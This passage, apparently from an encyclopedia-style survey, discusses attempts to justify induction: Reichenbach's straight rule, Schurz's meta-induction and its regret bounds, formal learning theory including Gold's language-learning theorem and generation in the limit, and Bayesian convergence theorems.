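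Franz Huber accepts that many rules succeed but does not consider this a defect. In *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, Huber (2017) argues that one can justify induction deductively relative to a particular end. In a later book, which Psillos and Stergiou discuss, he adds that all the convergent rules serve the end of finding the limit, so an inquirer may choose any of them. He compares this to the way logicians choose freely among different systems of rules for deductive logic. But the two cases differ in an important way, because equivalent systems of logic justify exactly the same inferences, whereas convergent rules can disagree about every finite body of evidence.

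Requiring a rule to find the practical limit would exclude some rivals to the straight rule. If a frequency settles down within 10,000 trials, the estimate from the rule with K = 1,000,000 is still close to one half by then, so that rule misses most practical limits. But the rule with K = 100 finds them nearly as well as the straight rule does. The requirement therefore narrows the range of acceptable short-run estimates, which long-run convergence alone leaves unrestricted, but it does not single one out.

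### Salmon's two conditions

In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), Reichenbach's former student Wesley Salmon tried to single out the straight rule by adding two requirements to convergence. *Normalizing conditions* require that the estimates for a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive attributes be non-negative and add up to 1. *Linguistic invariance* requires that an estimate not depend on the language used to describe the evidence.

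Together they exclude the rule with K = 1,000,000. Suppose that someone draws 1,000 red balls in a row. If she classifies balls as red or not red, she adds half a million to the count for each class and estimates the frequency of red at 0.5005. If she instead classifies them as red, blue or some other colour and adds the same amount to each count, her estimates are about 0.5005, 0.4995 and 0.4995, which add up to 1.4995. For the estimates to add up to 1, she can add only a third of a million to each count, but then her estimate for red falls to 0.334, although she has seen the same balls. The straight rule gives 1 for red under both classifications.

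Hacking (1965), in *Salmon's Vindication*, found this conclusion so remarkable that he recorded difficulties with it. One difficulty is that the two conditions don't exclude rules that depend on the order of the observations. Consider an inquirer who counts her first observation a million extra times and every other observation once. Her estimates add up to 1, don't depend on how she classifies the balls, and converge to the same limit as the straight rule's, since the extra weight of the first ball becomes negligible. But if the first ball is red and the next 999 are not, she estimates the frequency of red at 0.999. To exclude her rule, Salmon would need a further condition that the order of the evidence doesn't matter, which convergence does not imply. That condition is plausible for draws from an urn, but not for the weather or for a machine that is wearing out.

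Linguistic invariance is also a problem for the straight rule itself. Nelson Goodman called an object *grue* if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Suppose the date is still in the future and every emerald examined so far has been green. Then every one has also been grue, and the straight rule estimates the limiting frequency of both attributes at 1. But an emerald first observed from that date onwards is grue only if it is blue, so the two limits cannot both be 1. Bertrand Russell had used a similar device against Reichenbach in 1948, as Shaffer recounts. Russell took a class whose observed members all belong to a second class, and removed the next object from the second class. The rule then predicts that this object belongs to the reduced class, which is false by construction.

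Salmon responded by restricting which predicates an inquirer may use. This removes the contradiction, but it fits awkwardly with his requirement that the choice of language should make no difference, because the straight rule now works only in an approved language. A defender of this restriction has to explain why "green" belongs in that language and "grue" does not, without relying on how well "green" has worked so far.

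In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon (1991) acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most philosophers, but still maintained that the programme could succeed given certain additional considerations. He found a crucial one in Reichenbach's own writings. In the same year, Kelly (1991) wrote that the vindication had almost no philosophical following, though it had inspired the formal theory of learning. Neither Salmon's conditions nor Reichenbach's appeals to simplicity and risk explain why someone who has seen 1,000 successes should expect another one.

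### The soothsayer

The problem of rivals does not affect the premise that no method can succeed when there is no limiting frequency. This premise is true if success means finding a limit, but people want predictions, and someone might predict events that have no such limit. Briesen's example is a soothsayer who foresees whether the next person to eat a death cap mushroom will die, in a world where the proportion of deaths never approaches a limit.

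The sequence of growing blocks shows that induction about the events can do much worse than an available alternative, even in the long run, and that the alternative doesn't require magic. Anyone who knows the rule for the blocks can predict every observation. An inquirer who always predicts whichever outcome has been more frequent so far is wrong for about the first third of every new block, and her overall success rate swings between about one half and two thirds.

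Reichenbach replied that people would still need induction to certify the soothsayer, because her claim to foresee the future is no reason to believe her. They would have to record how often she is right. If her predictions are reliable, this frequency has a high limit, and the straight rule will converge to it. For the same reason, he refused to include clairvoyance among the methods known to converge until an inductive test had shown that it does.

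This is a good reason to apply induction to the soothsayer's record, but it does not vindicate applying induction to mushrooms. Brian Skyrms distinguished a lower level, at which a method predicts events, from a higher level, at which someone predicts how well the methods will do. Reichenbach's reply shows that we can use higher-level induction to recognize a successful soothsayer, but it leaves open that she predicts events better than lower-level induction does. However, an inductivist who has identified her as successful would presumably start taking her advice, and could then share in her success.

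### Weighting predictors by their past success

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed this thought into a theory of *meta-induction*, which applies induction to the track records of prediction methods as well as to events. He imagines a game in which a finite pool of methods predicts a sequence of events one at a time. The meta-inductivist sees their predictions before making her own. Events and predictions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss in each round is the distance between the prediction and the event.

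Briesen shows that the obvious strategy, copying whichever method was right last time, can fail badly. Suppose two methods always make opposite predictions of 0 and 1, and take turns being right. Each is right half the time, but someone who copies the latest winner is always wrong. Any strategy that predicts only 0 or 1 by a fixed rule can fail in this way. If one method always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, the meta-inductivist could be wrong in every round, while the better of the two methods is right at least half the time.

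Schurz's solution is to predict a weighted average of all the methods' predictions, with larger weights for methods that have done better. With the two alternating methods, the resulting predictions are near 0.5 and the average loss is about 0.5, as low as either method's.

The mathematical results come from computer science. The *regret* of a predictor is how much more loss she has suffered than a given rival on the same data. Suppose that there are N methods and T rounds. Each method starts with a weight of 1, and after every round the meta-inductivist multiplies its weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number that determines how strongly she reacts to errors. Her regret relative to the best method is then at most √((T ln N)/2), provided that she chooses η suitably. The proof compares two limits on the total weight:

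- *From below*: after T rounds, the total weight is at least that of the best method alone, which is e^(−ηL*), where L* is that method's total loss.
- *From above*: the total weight starts at N. In each round it ends up at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times as large as before, where ℓ is the meta-inductivist's own loss in that round. This follows from a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, together with the fact that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average loss. After T rounds the total is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is her total loss.

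The lower limit cannot exceed the upper one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √((T ln N)/2). For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and the regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. Adding more methods raises this bound slowly, to only about 83 for a million methods.

This guarantee is stronger than Reichenbach's in a way that matters for finite evidence. It holds for every data stream, whether or not any frequency has a limit, and it specifies in advance how much the meta-inductivist can lose by a given round, so it is uniform, whereas Reichenbach's is only pointwise. It also rules out the rivals that are slowest to respond to evidence. If one of ten methods is always right and the other nine are always completely wrong, someone who gives all ten equal weight for the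 first million rounds will have lost 900 after 1,000 rounds, far more than the guarantee's bound of 34.

Several ways of weighting methods have good guarantees, however. Schurz prefers to weight each method by its *attractivity*, the amount by which its success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's, and to ignore methods that have done worse than she has. Her regret is then at most √(TN), or 100 in the example of 10 methods and 1,000 rounds. Briesen writes that only attractivity weighting is optimal in the short run, but exponential weighting has a smaller upper limit on regret in this example. A milder version of the problem of rivals therefore remains, since two meta-inductivists who use different acceptable weightings can make different predictions.

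### Optimal among what is available

The guarantee compares the meta-inductivist only with methods whose predictions she can see. A soothsayer who keeps his predictions secret can outperform her by any amount. The result as stated also requires a finite pool of methods, though regret bounds for infinite pools are possible if the methods start with unequal weights. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has asked whether meta-induction remains optimal if people keep adding new methods to the pool, as scientists do.

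A method can do nearly as well as the best available one and still do badly, just as Reichenbach's patient may choose the best treatment on offer and still die. If the best of ten methods loses 600 over 1,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist could lose as much as 634 under the guarantee. If all the events are 0 or 1, she could have lost no more than 500 by predicting 0.5 every time. Adding this method to the pool would limit her losses, but it would not make the events predictable.

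Scientists usually predict events from past events, without averaging the predictions of clairvoyants and astrologers, so they are mostly not meta-inductivists either. To justify this practice, Schurz adds the empirical premise that ordinary induction has been much more successful so far than non-inductive methods. Meta-induction favours successful methods, so it now favours ordinary induction. Schurz argues that this isn't circular, because the case for meta-induction is mathematical and does not rely on ordinary induction.

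Sterkenburg objects that the premise is too weak, because ordinary induction must have done so much better than its rivals that it receives nearly all the weight. Briesen and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both discuss this objection. In the example with ten methods, suppose that ordinary induction has lost 20 less than each of its nine rivals. With η at 0.136, it has only about 63% of the total weight, so the meta-inductivist's prediction may still differ considerably from ordinary induction's. If its lead grows to 50, its share is about 99%, and the two predictions nearly coincide.

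Even then, she has justified only agreeing with ordinary induction in the next round. If ordinary induction started to fail tomorrow, she would gradually abandon it, while someone committed to ordinary induction would not. Briesen adds that meta-induction covers predictions of particular events but not the general laws that scientists also infer. He also asks why scientists should not become meta-inductivists, if meta-induction is the method with the proof.

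### Free lunches

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict Schurz's result. In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that all learning methods make the same average error on unseen cases, if one gives equal weight to every possible way the world could be. For example, if all sequences of zeros and ones are equally probable, the next event is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever happened before. Someone who predicts a number p loses p if the event is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1, so her expected loss is always one half, whether she is a meta-inductivist or a soothsayer.

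The two results are compatible. Suppose the meta-inductivist's pool contains one method that always predicts 0 and another that always predicts 1. Over 1,000 rounds she can fall at most about 19 behind the method that always predicts 1, but when every event is 0, she finishes more than 980 ahead of it. The averages are still equal because the more common sequences on which she does slightly worse offset the rarer ones on which she does much better.

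Schurz discussed Wolpert's theorems in his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*, and Wolpert replied in 2021. They disagree about which probabilities to give to the possible sequences. If every sequence is equally probable, seeing 1,000 ones in a row doesn't change the probability that the next event is a one, so this assumption rules out induction from the start. Schurz preferred to make every *frequency* of ones equally probable. After 1,000 ones, the next event is then a one with probability 1,001/1,002. Wolpert objected that experiments in statistical physics contradict Schurz's assumption. He also stressed that his theorems do not depend on making all sequences equally probable, because loosely speaking, one method beats another on as many probability assignments as it loses on.

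Wolpert nonetheless accepted that meta-induction offers a particular kind of free lunch. His theorems compare the average errors of methods taken separately, whereas the regret bound compares the errors of one method with those of another on the same sequence. The disagreement does not affect the bound, which holds for every sequence and needs no probabilities. But it matters to anyone who wants to conclude that the meta-inductivist will *probably* predict well, because that conclusion depends on a probability assignment, which the bound does not supply.

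### Applying the straight rule to methods

Briesen's own defence stays closer to Reichenbach. He lets people predict events by whatever methods they use, and applies the straight rule only to judge which methods are reliable. He calls a method reliable if its frequency of correct predictions converges to a limit above some threshold, such as 0.8. If a method is reliable, the straight rule's estimate of that limit will eventually stay above the threshold. If no method is reliable, no procedure will find a reliable one. The soothsayer is no longer a counterexample, because her method is one of those being assessed.

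Briesen points out that the definition of reliability excludes a method whose success rate swings forever between 0.81 and 0.99, because it has no limiting frequency, even though most people would be very happy with such a method. He suggests either accepting this result or loosening the definition to require only that the frequency stay within a fixed range.

Like Schurz, Briesen then adds an empirical step. Applied to the actual record, the straight rule favours scientific methods over clairvoyants and faith healers. He argues that this justifies the methods themselves as well as their next predictions, and that it extends to general laws, because one can count how many of a method's laws turn out to be false. But a law that nobody has refuted yet may still be false, so a method's record with laws is never as complete as its record with mushrooms.

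Briesen concedes that his defence shares two difficulties with Reichenbach's, the dependence on the long run and the existence of rival rules. The rival rules especially weaken his empirical step. Suppose that a scientific method has been right 900 times in 1,000 and a clairvoyant 200 times. The straight rule estimates their long-run success rates at 0.9 and 0.2, which identifies the scientific method as reliable. The rule with K = 1,000,000 gives estimates of about 0.5004 and 0.4997, so neither method counts as reliable. If both methods maintain their success rates, the two rules will eventually agree, but the second will not classify the scientific method as reliable until that method has made about three million predictions.

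## Formal learning theory on which questions can be settled in the limit

Reichenbach defended one rule for finding the limit of a frequency. In the 1960s his student Hilary Putnam extended the approach to inductive questions in general, and the cognitive scientist Mark Gold independently applied the same standard to language learning. Philosophers including Kevin Kelly, Clark Glymour, Oliver Schulte and Konstantin Genin have since developed Putnam's and Gold's work into *formal learning theory*.

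The theory's basic standard is *identification in the limit*. A method meets it if, on every data stream that the background assumptions allow, the method changes its hypothesis only finitely many times and settles on the correct one. The inquirer does not have to know that this has happened. This standard extends the pointwise convergence in the raven example to any list of competing hypotheses.

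Learning theorists look for methods suited to particular questions rather than one method for every question. Putnam had criticized Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic for missing patterns that other methods would detect. The theory's advice has the form "if you want to answer this question, and you assume this much, use that method", and it comes with a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this advice to Kant's hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they have a certain aim. To show that a question can be settled, a learning theorist describes a method and proves that it succeeds on every possible data stream. To show that it can't, she proves that every method fails on at least one.

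### Verifiable and refutable hypotheses

The theory classifies hypotheses by what a finite number of observations can establish about them:

- A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, the inquirer will eventually have observations that entail it.
- A hypothesis is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, the inquirer will eventually have observations that contradict it.

Both definitions presuppose the background assumptions. If any non-black raven that exists will eventually be observed, "some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable, and "all ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. "The first raven is black" is both verifiable and refutable.

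Some hypotheses can be neither verified nor refuted by a finite amount of evidence. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, give the example of the hypothesis that there are only finitely many types of elementary particle. If physicists report every year whether they have discovered a new type, no finite series of reports settles the matter, because the discoveries could then stop for good or continue forever.

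Refutability in this sense is stricter than Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific hypothesis conflict with some possible observation. The hypothesis that there are exactly 37 elementary particles meets Popper's requirement, since discovering a 38th would contradict it. But if there are only 36, the hypothesis is false and no observation will ever contradict it.

A disjunction of verifiable hypotheses is verifiable, even if it has infinitely many parts, because observations will eventually verify whichever part is true. A conjunction of finitely many verifiable hypotheses is verifiable too, but an infinite conjunction may not be. For each n, "raven n is black" is verifiable, but the conjunction of all these statements, "all ravens are black", is not. Mathematicians use the same rules to define open sets in topology, so learning theorists can apply topological theorems to questions about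 evidence.

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that induction cannot establish a universal claim. If people review only some cases, one of the others may contradict the claim, and they cannot review all of them if there are infinitely many. Learning theorists agree that such claims cannot be verified, but they deny that an inquirer has to verify a claim to settle on it when it is true.

### The characterization theorem

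Suppose that an inquirer has a finite or countably infinite list of hypotheses, and that her background assumptions imply that exactly one of them is true. A theorem in Kelly's 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* specifies when she can find it:

*Some method identifies the true hypothesis in the limit if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses.*

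We can prove that a method exists when the hypotheses have this form by constructing one. Each hypothesis is a disjunction of refutable ones, which we call its versions. There are countably many hypotheses with countably many versions each, so all the versions fit into a single list. At each stage, the inquirer finds the first version on the list that her evidence has not contradicted and conjectures the hypothesis it belongs to. At least one version is true. Only finitely many versions come before the first true one, and all of them are false and refutable, so her evidence eventually contradicts every one. From then on, she always conjectures the true hypothesis.

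For the other direction, suppose some method identifies the truth, and let H be any hypothesis on the list. For each number n, consider the claim that the method will output H at every stage from n onwards. This claim is refutable, because if it is false, the method will output something else at stage n or later. It also entails H, because the method never settles on a false hypothesis. And if H is true, the claim is true for some n, because the method settles on H. H is therefore equivalent to the disjunction of these claims, which completes the proof.

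The method in the first half of the proof resembles Popper's rule of keeping a conjecture until the evidence refutes it. But the inquirer keeps a stronger, refutable version of her hypothesis, and the hypothesis itself need not be refutable.

### Swans with exceptions

Suppose an ornithologist observes an endless series of swans. She assumes that either all but finitely many of them are white or all but finitely many are black, and she wants to know which. Neither hypothesis is refutable, because she can dismiss any finite number of swans of the wrong colour as exceptions.

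Keeping a conjecture until the evidence refutes it can fail. If a learner starts with "all but finitely many swans are white" and every swan after the hundredth is black, she will keep her false conjecture forever, because no finite number of observations can refute it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a successful rule in which the ornithologist starts with either hypothesis and switches to the other only when more than 70% of the swans she has seen are of the other colour. If all but finitely many swans are black, the share of black ones approaches 100%. Eventually it stays above 70%, and she holds the correct hypothesis from then on. The same reasoning applies if all but finitely many are white. If the first 100 swans are white and all the others black, she switches to the black hypothesis at the 234th black swan, when the black share reaches 234/334, or just over 70%.

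The theorem explains why the question has a solution. "All but finitely many swans are white" is equivalent to "no swan is black, or at most one is, or at most two are, and so on". Each part is refutable, since "at most two swans are black" fails as soon as a third black swan appears. If she lists the refutable claims about both colours in the order "no black swans", "no white swans", "at most one black swan", "at most one white swan" and so on, the method from the proof conjectures whichever colour has been more common so far, with ties going to white. On the same data she switches at the 101st black swan, so a solution does not require the 70% threshold.

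Popper's recipe thus works for the ravens but not for the swans. Less controversial advice can also fail, even the seemingly obvious rule that an inquirer should reject a hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it. Schulte reports a problem he and Kelly devised in which a computable method can determine in the limit whether a hypothesis is correct, but only if it is allowed to break this rule. A reasoner with limited logical powers may not recognize a contradiction immediately, and may need more data to do so.

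### Particles and frequencies

The ornithologist succeeds because she assumes that one colour will eventually take over. Without an assumption like this, some similar questions, such as whether there are finitely many types of particle, have no solution.

To see why, take any method that answers "finitely many" or "infinitely many" each year. We can construct a data stream on which it fails. Physicists discover nothing new until the method answers "finitely many", which it must eventually do, because that answer would be correct if the discoveries had stopped for good. They then discover one new type, and nothing more until the method repeats the answer. If this pattern continues forever, there are infinitely many types, but the method answers "finitely many" infinitely often and so never settles on the truth.

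A weaker kind of success is still possible. Suppose an inquirer answers "infinitely many" in years with a discovery and "finitely many" in all other years. If the number of types is finite, she eventually settles on the right answer. If it is infinite, she may waver forever, but she never settles on the wrong one. Kelly calls this *verification in the limit*.

The hypothesis that a limiting frequency has a particular value cannot even be verified in the limit, which would require a method that settles on "yes" if and only if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the frequency of ones in a sequence has the limit 0.5, and assume that this frequency has some limit. An adversary steers the frequency toward 0.6 until the method answers "no". The method must eventually do so, because otherwise it would settle on "yes" for a sequence whose limit is 0.6. The adversary then steers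 the frequency toward 0.55 until the method answers "no" again, then toward 0.525, and so on. The limit is 0.5, yet the method answers "no" infinitely often and so never settles on "yes".

Kelly's book classifies such hypotheses as *gradually verifiable*, meaning that an inquirer can assign them a degree of confidence that approaches 1 if and only if they are true. For the hypothesis that the limiting relative frequency is 0.5, the number 1 − |fₙ − 0.5| behaves this way, where fₙ is the frequency after n observations. But if the hypothesis is false, her confidence may still come close to 1 again and again, so she can never be sure that it isn't approaching 1. Similarly, the estimates given by Reichenbach's straight rule approach the limit but may never settle on it.

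A coin with independent tosses is easier, since the adversary cannot choose how it lands. Genin and Kelly proved a statistical counterpart of the characterization theorem, for methods whose chance of giving the true answer approaches 100%. A hypothesis is verifiable in this setting if some test has a small chance of accepting it when false and a chance approaching 100% of accepting it when true. *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference* gives the example of a standard t-test, which can verify in this sense that the mean of a normal distribution is not exactly zero.

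An inquirer may also settle every question in a collection without ever settling all of them together. In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, Kelly and Glymour (1989) distinguish converging to the complete truth all at once from settling each sentence at some time or other. Someone who records the colour of each raven settles "raven n is black" at stage n, but she never reaches a stage where she has settled it for every n. Kelly and Glymour found that convergence becomes harder as the language for stating hypotheses becomes richer.

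### Learning a language from examples

Gold's best-known result concerns languages, which he treated as sets of strings. A teacher presents only strings from an unknown language, in any order and with any repetitions, and eventually presents every one. The teacher never comments on the learner's guesses. Gold proved in 1967 that if the possible languages include every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner can identify all of them in the limit.

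Let L be an infinite language with strings s₁, s₂, s₃, …, and suppose that a learner can identify every finite language. The teacher repeats s₁ until the learner guesses the language that contains only s₁. The learner must eventually do so, because s₁ repeated forever is a permissible presentation of that language. The teacher then repeats s₂ until the learner guesses the language that contains only s₁ and s₂, and continues this way with s₃ and the rest. Every string in L eventually appears, so this is a presentation of L. But the learner keeps guessing larger finite languages and never settles on L.

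Dana Angluin later worked out which classes of languages a learner can identify. Each language in the class must contain a finite set of strings that is not contained in any proper subset of that language that is also in the class. In Gold's class, L has no such set, because every finite set of its strings is itself a language in the class.

The difficulty comes from the lack of negative examples. Suppose the teacher also presented strings from outside the language, so that every string eventually appeared with a correct label. "The language is L" would then be refutable, because any other language differs from L on at least one string, whose label would eventually appear. By the characterization theorem, a learner could then identify the true language in any countable class.

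Johnson (2004) discusses how cognitive scientists have connected Gold's theorem with the view that children have innate knowledge of language. According to this argument, if children receive no negative examples, something else must prevent them from adopting a language that is too expressive, most plausibly an innate ability specific to language. Gold's theorem supports only part of this argument. It implies that a learner who receives only positive examples cannot learn every class of languages, so children must bring some restriction to the task or receive better evidence than Gold's learner does. It does not imply that the restriction is specific to language. Gold also allows the teacher to present examples in the order that is worst for the learner, which parents have no reason to do.

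### Minds that no behaviour can tell apart

Someone who saw the whole infinite presentation in Gold's problem would know the language, but some other questions would remain open even with the complete data stream. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, looked for such questions in a field where psychologists try to infer how the normal mind is organized from the abilities people lose after brain injuries.

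Glymour represented a mind as a diagram in which arrows lead from inputs, such as a written word, through unobserved modules to outputs, such as saying the word aloud. An injury removes modules or arrows, and a patient loses an ability if the injury breaks any path the ability requires. He assumed that all normal people have the same diagram and that every possible injury will eventually occur in some patient. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they mostly make the psychologist's task easier, so dropping them will not make an impossible task possible.

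Two diagrams can be indistinguishable. Suppose, for example, that normal people can repeat spoken words and read written words aloud. In one diagram, each ability has its own module. In another, both abilities use a single module, with separate arrows into and out of it for each ability. Under the first diagram, injuring one module removes one ability, and injuring both removes both. Under the second, injuring an arrow removes one ability, and injuring the module removes both. Both diagrams predict the same combinations of abilities, so no method can tell from these combinations which diagram is right.

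This matters for how psychologists interpret a *double dissociation*, in which one patient has lost the first ability but kept the second, and another patient the reverse. Many psychologists consider such pairs especially important evidence. In the example, a double dissociation would show that the two abilities do not depend on exactly the same parts, but not that they have separate modules.

Jeffrey Bub replied in the same year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he showed that if psychologists accept restrictive assumptions about how modules are connected, complete evidence about behaviour does determine the diagram. A method that always conjectures a diagram with as few possible paths as the evidence allows will then find it. The results are compatible, and psychologists still have to decide whether Bub's assumptions are reasonable. Glymour also considered the extent to which richer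 kinds of evidence could help.

### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setting but gave the learner a task closer to that of a large language model. After each example, the learner must produce a string. It succeeds if, from some time on, every string it produces belongs to the unknown language and has not yet appeared among the examples. All the languages must be infinite, or the learner could run out of new strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of such languages, including lists for which identification is impossible.

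Sets of evenly spaced integers illustrate the difference between generating new members of a set and identifying the set. Some of these sets start at a certain number and continue upwards, and others extend in both directions. If a learner has seen 7 and 10, the set must also contain 13, 16, 19 and so on, so the learner can produce these numbers without knowing whether 4 belongs. But it cannot identify the set in the limit. If the set contains all integers, an adversary can lead the learner to guess "everything from −1 upwards", then "everything from −2 upwards", and so on forever.

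Usually the examples do not guarantee that any particular new string is valid, so the general algorithm has to output strings that may be invalid. Using each listed language in turn until an example contradicts it does not always work. Suppose the first language on the list is all positive integers and the true language, further down, is the even numbers. Even numbers never contradict the first language, so the learner may keep producing odd numbers forever.

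Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by favouring smaller languages. They call a language *critical* if it contains all the examples so far and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also contains those examples. After t examples, the learner picks the last critical language among the first t on the list and produces a new string from it.

To see why this works, suppose that the true language K is number z on the list. Any earlier language that lacks one of K's strings is eliminated when that string appears as an example. There are only finitely many earlier languages, so eventually all those that remain contain K, and K is critical from then on. Once t is also at least z, the learner picks either K or a critical language further down the list, which by definition is contained in K. In both cases the string it produces belongs to K.

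For instance, suppose the first three languages are all positive integers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, and the true language is the even numbers. If the examples so far are 4, 8 and 12, the learner picks the multiples of 4. This is the wrong language, but all its members are even, so the output is still valid.

If the list of languages is finite, the guarantee can even be uniform. Let m be the largest number of strings shared by any selection of languages from the list that has only finitely many strings in common. Once the learner has seen more than m distinct examples, the languages that contain them all must share infinitely many strings. The learner can then safely produce any shared string that has not yet appeared. As with the ravens, the guarantee is uniform because the evidence and the assumptions together entail that the answer is correct.

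The general algorithm may cover only a small part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a generator has to sacrifice breadth for validity. It does if breadth means that the generator must eventually be able to produce all the strings in the true language and no others, because anyone who knew which strings it could produce could then identify the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) relates this trade-off to hallucination (producing invalid output) and mode collapse (producing only a narrow range of output) in generative models. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) relaxes the requirement by letting a generator make errors forever and measuring its precision and recall, roughly the share of its output that is valid and the share of the language that it covers.

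Checking a generator can be harder than building one. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a detector that sees examples from the true language and must decide whether a model's outputs all belong to it. Gold's argument applies here. Suppose that the model produces every string s₁, s₂, … of an infinite language L, and that the true language is either L or a finite part of it. A teacher can repeat s₁ until the detector reports a hallucination, then present s₂ until it does so again, and continue through all of L. The true language is then L and the model never hallucinates, but the detector reports hallucinations infinitely often. If the detector also receives incorrect strings labelled as incorrect, it can succeed in the limit by assuming that the model never hallucinates until one of the model's outputs appears with that label.

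Other work examines how far the positive result extends. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for generation that also covers uncountable families of languages, but it does not bound the number of distinct examples a generator needs. *GenLimitLib* (2026), which describes a library of formal proofs about generation, considers an adversary who can present a generator's own earlier outputs to it as examples. In this setting, suppose the generator must always propose a whole language from a fixed family, and its proposals must eventually lie within the true language. Then there is a family of three languages on which every deterministic generator fails, even with unlimited memory.

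### How much the assumptions do

Learning theorists agree with the sceptic that the next raven may be white, that for some questions no method is guaranteed to find the truth, and that a long-run guarantee does not determine what to conjecture today unless the inquirer has further aims, such as changing her mind as rarely as possible. They disagree with the sceptic only about questions for which some method provably reaches the truth and permanently suspending judgment does not.

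Even there, the proof depends on background assumptions, and a critic may say that the result comes entirely from them. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, complained that Kelly takes a scientist's assumptions as given, although scientists often consider investigating them an important part of their work. Kelly had written that he neither endorsed nor disputed such assumptions, and asked only whether they would make reliable induction possible. Suppes granted that another scientist who does not share the assumptions could investigate them.

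Suppes also thought that Kelly's theory was very far from scientific practice, and noted that the book analysed no scientific example in detail. Schulte has since supplied one from particle physics. His method conjectures conservation laws that permit every observed reaction and rule out as many unobserved reactions as possible. On the available data, its laws make the same predictions as those physicists adopted, including the conservation of electric charge. This shows that the theory can apply to real science, but the guarantee still assumes that conservation laws can account for all the reactions that occur.

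The best reply to the critic is that the characterization theorem specifies how much an inquirer has to assume. Its condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so she can use it to check whether a weaker assumption would be enough. The ornithologist, for example, can allow for a third possibility, that from some point on the swans alternate between white and black. This is equivalent to a disjunction of the refutable claims that they alternate from the first swan on, from the second swan on, and so on. She can therefore still find out in the limit which of the three patterns is correct. But if she allows for every sequence of colours, she can no longer settle whether all but finitely many swans are white.

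But knowing which assumption she needs does not give her a reason to believe it, and asking another scientist to check it may not help. Her original assumption was that one colour will eventually take over, which means the colour changes only finitely often from one swan to the next. Checking this is the particle problem again, with colour changes in place of new particles, and no method can settle it in the limit without a further assumption.

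## Bayesian convergence and the search for a universal learner

Learning theorists ask what an inquirer must assume to reach the truth. Bayesians put these assumptions into her starting beliefs. A Bayesian begins with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis about the data stream, and updates it by *conditionalization*. After each observation, she discards the possibilities it rules out and rescales the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1, which gives her *posterior*. She can prove that her own prior assigns probability 1 to her posterior converging to the truth.

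### Certain of success

Suppose an ornithologist assigns a probability of 1/2 to "all ravens are black", and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to the first non-black raven being the first, second, third and so on that she observes. After n black ravens, her probability that all ravens are black is 1/(1 + 2^(−n)), which exceeds 0.999 after ten. It falls to zero when she observes a non-black raven. She therefore converges to the truth in every possible world.

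Another ornithologist treats ravens like tosses of a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally probable. After n black ravens, her probability that the next one is black is (n + 1)/(n + 2). But her probability that the next N ravens are all black is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. She therefore gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero at every stage, and will never learn that it is true if it is. She is nonetheless certain that she will converge to the truth, because she also gives zero probability to the one data stream on which she fails.

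Paul Lévy published the general theorem in 1937. Zaffora Blando explains in *Pride and Probability* that it implies that, for any hypothesis about the data stream, a Bayesian is certain, with probability one, that her posterior will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Joseph Doob applied such reasoning to statistics. According to the summary in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), he proved that if any consistent estimator exists, the streams on which a Bayesian fails to find the true parameter have a total prior probability of zero. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version for hypotheses stated in a formal language.

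The proof for a hypothesis H has three steps:

1. For any small number ε, there is a claim C that the first m observations settle and that agrees with H except with probability less than ε.
2. Her probability that H and C disagree starts below ε and then behaves like the fortune of a gambler in a fair game. Such a gambler has a chance of at most √ε of ever reaching √ε.
3. From observation m onwards she knows whether C is true. Unless the gambler's luck in step 2 occurs, her probability for H stays within √ε of 1 if C is true and of 0 if C is false.

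With ε = 0.0001, she can name a number m and be about 99% sure that her posterior will stay within 0.01 of the truth from observation m on. As ε shrinks to zero, she becomes certain that it will converge. She can name m in advance only because she treats worlds where convergence takes longer as improbable. No method can guarantee such a bound for the ravens in every world. The first ornithologist is 99.6% sure that seven ravens will be enough, but if the first exception is raven 1,000, she will be confidently wrong for most of the first 999.

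The theorem covers only questions that could be answered from the complete data stream. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives the example of a coin that favours either heads or tails and may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal its bias but not its denomination, which a Bayesian need not expect to learn from them.

### Why the truth needs positive weight

The theorem is about the inquirer's own probabilities, so it does not connect her expectations with the world. *Dominance* provides that connection. Suppose chance governs the observations, and let μ be the measure that gives the true chance of every event. Her prior ξ dominates μ if ξ assigns positive probability to every event that has a positive chance under μ.

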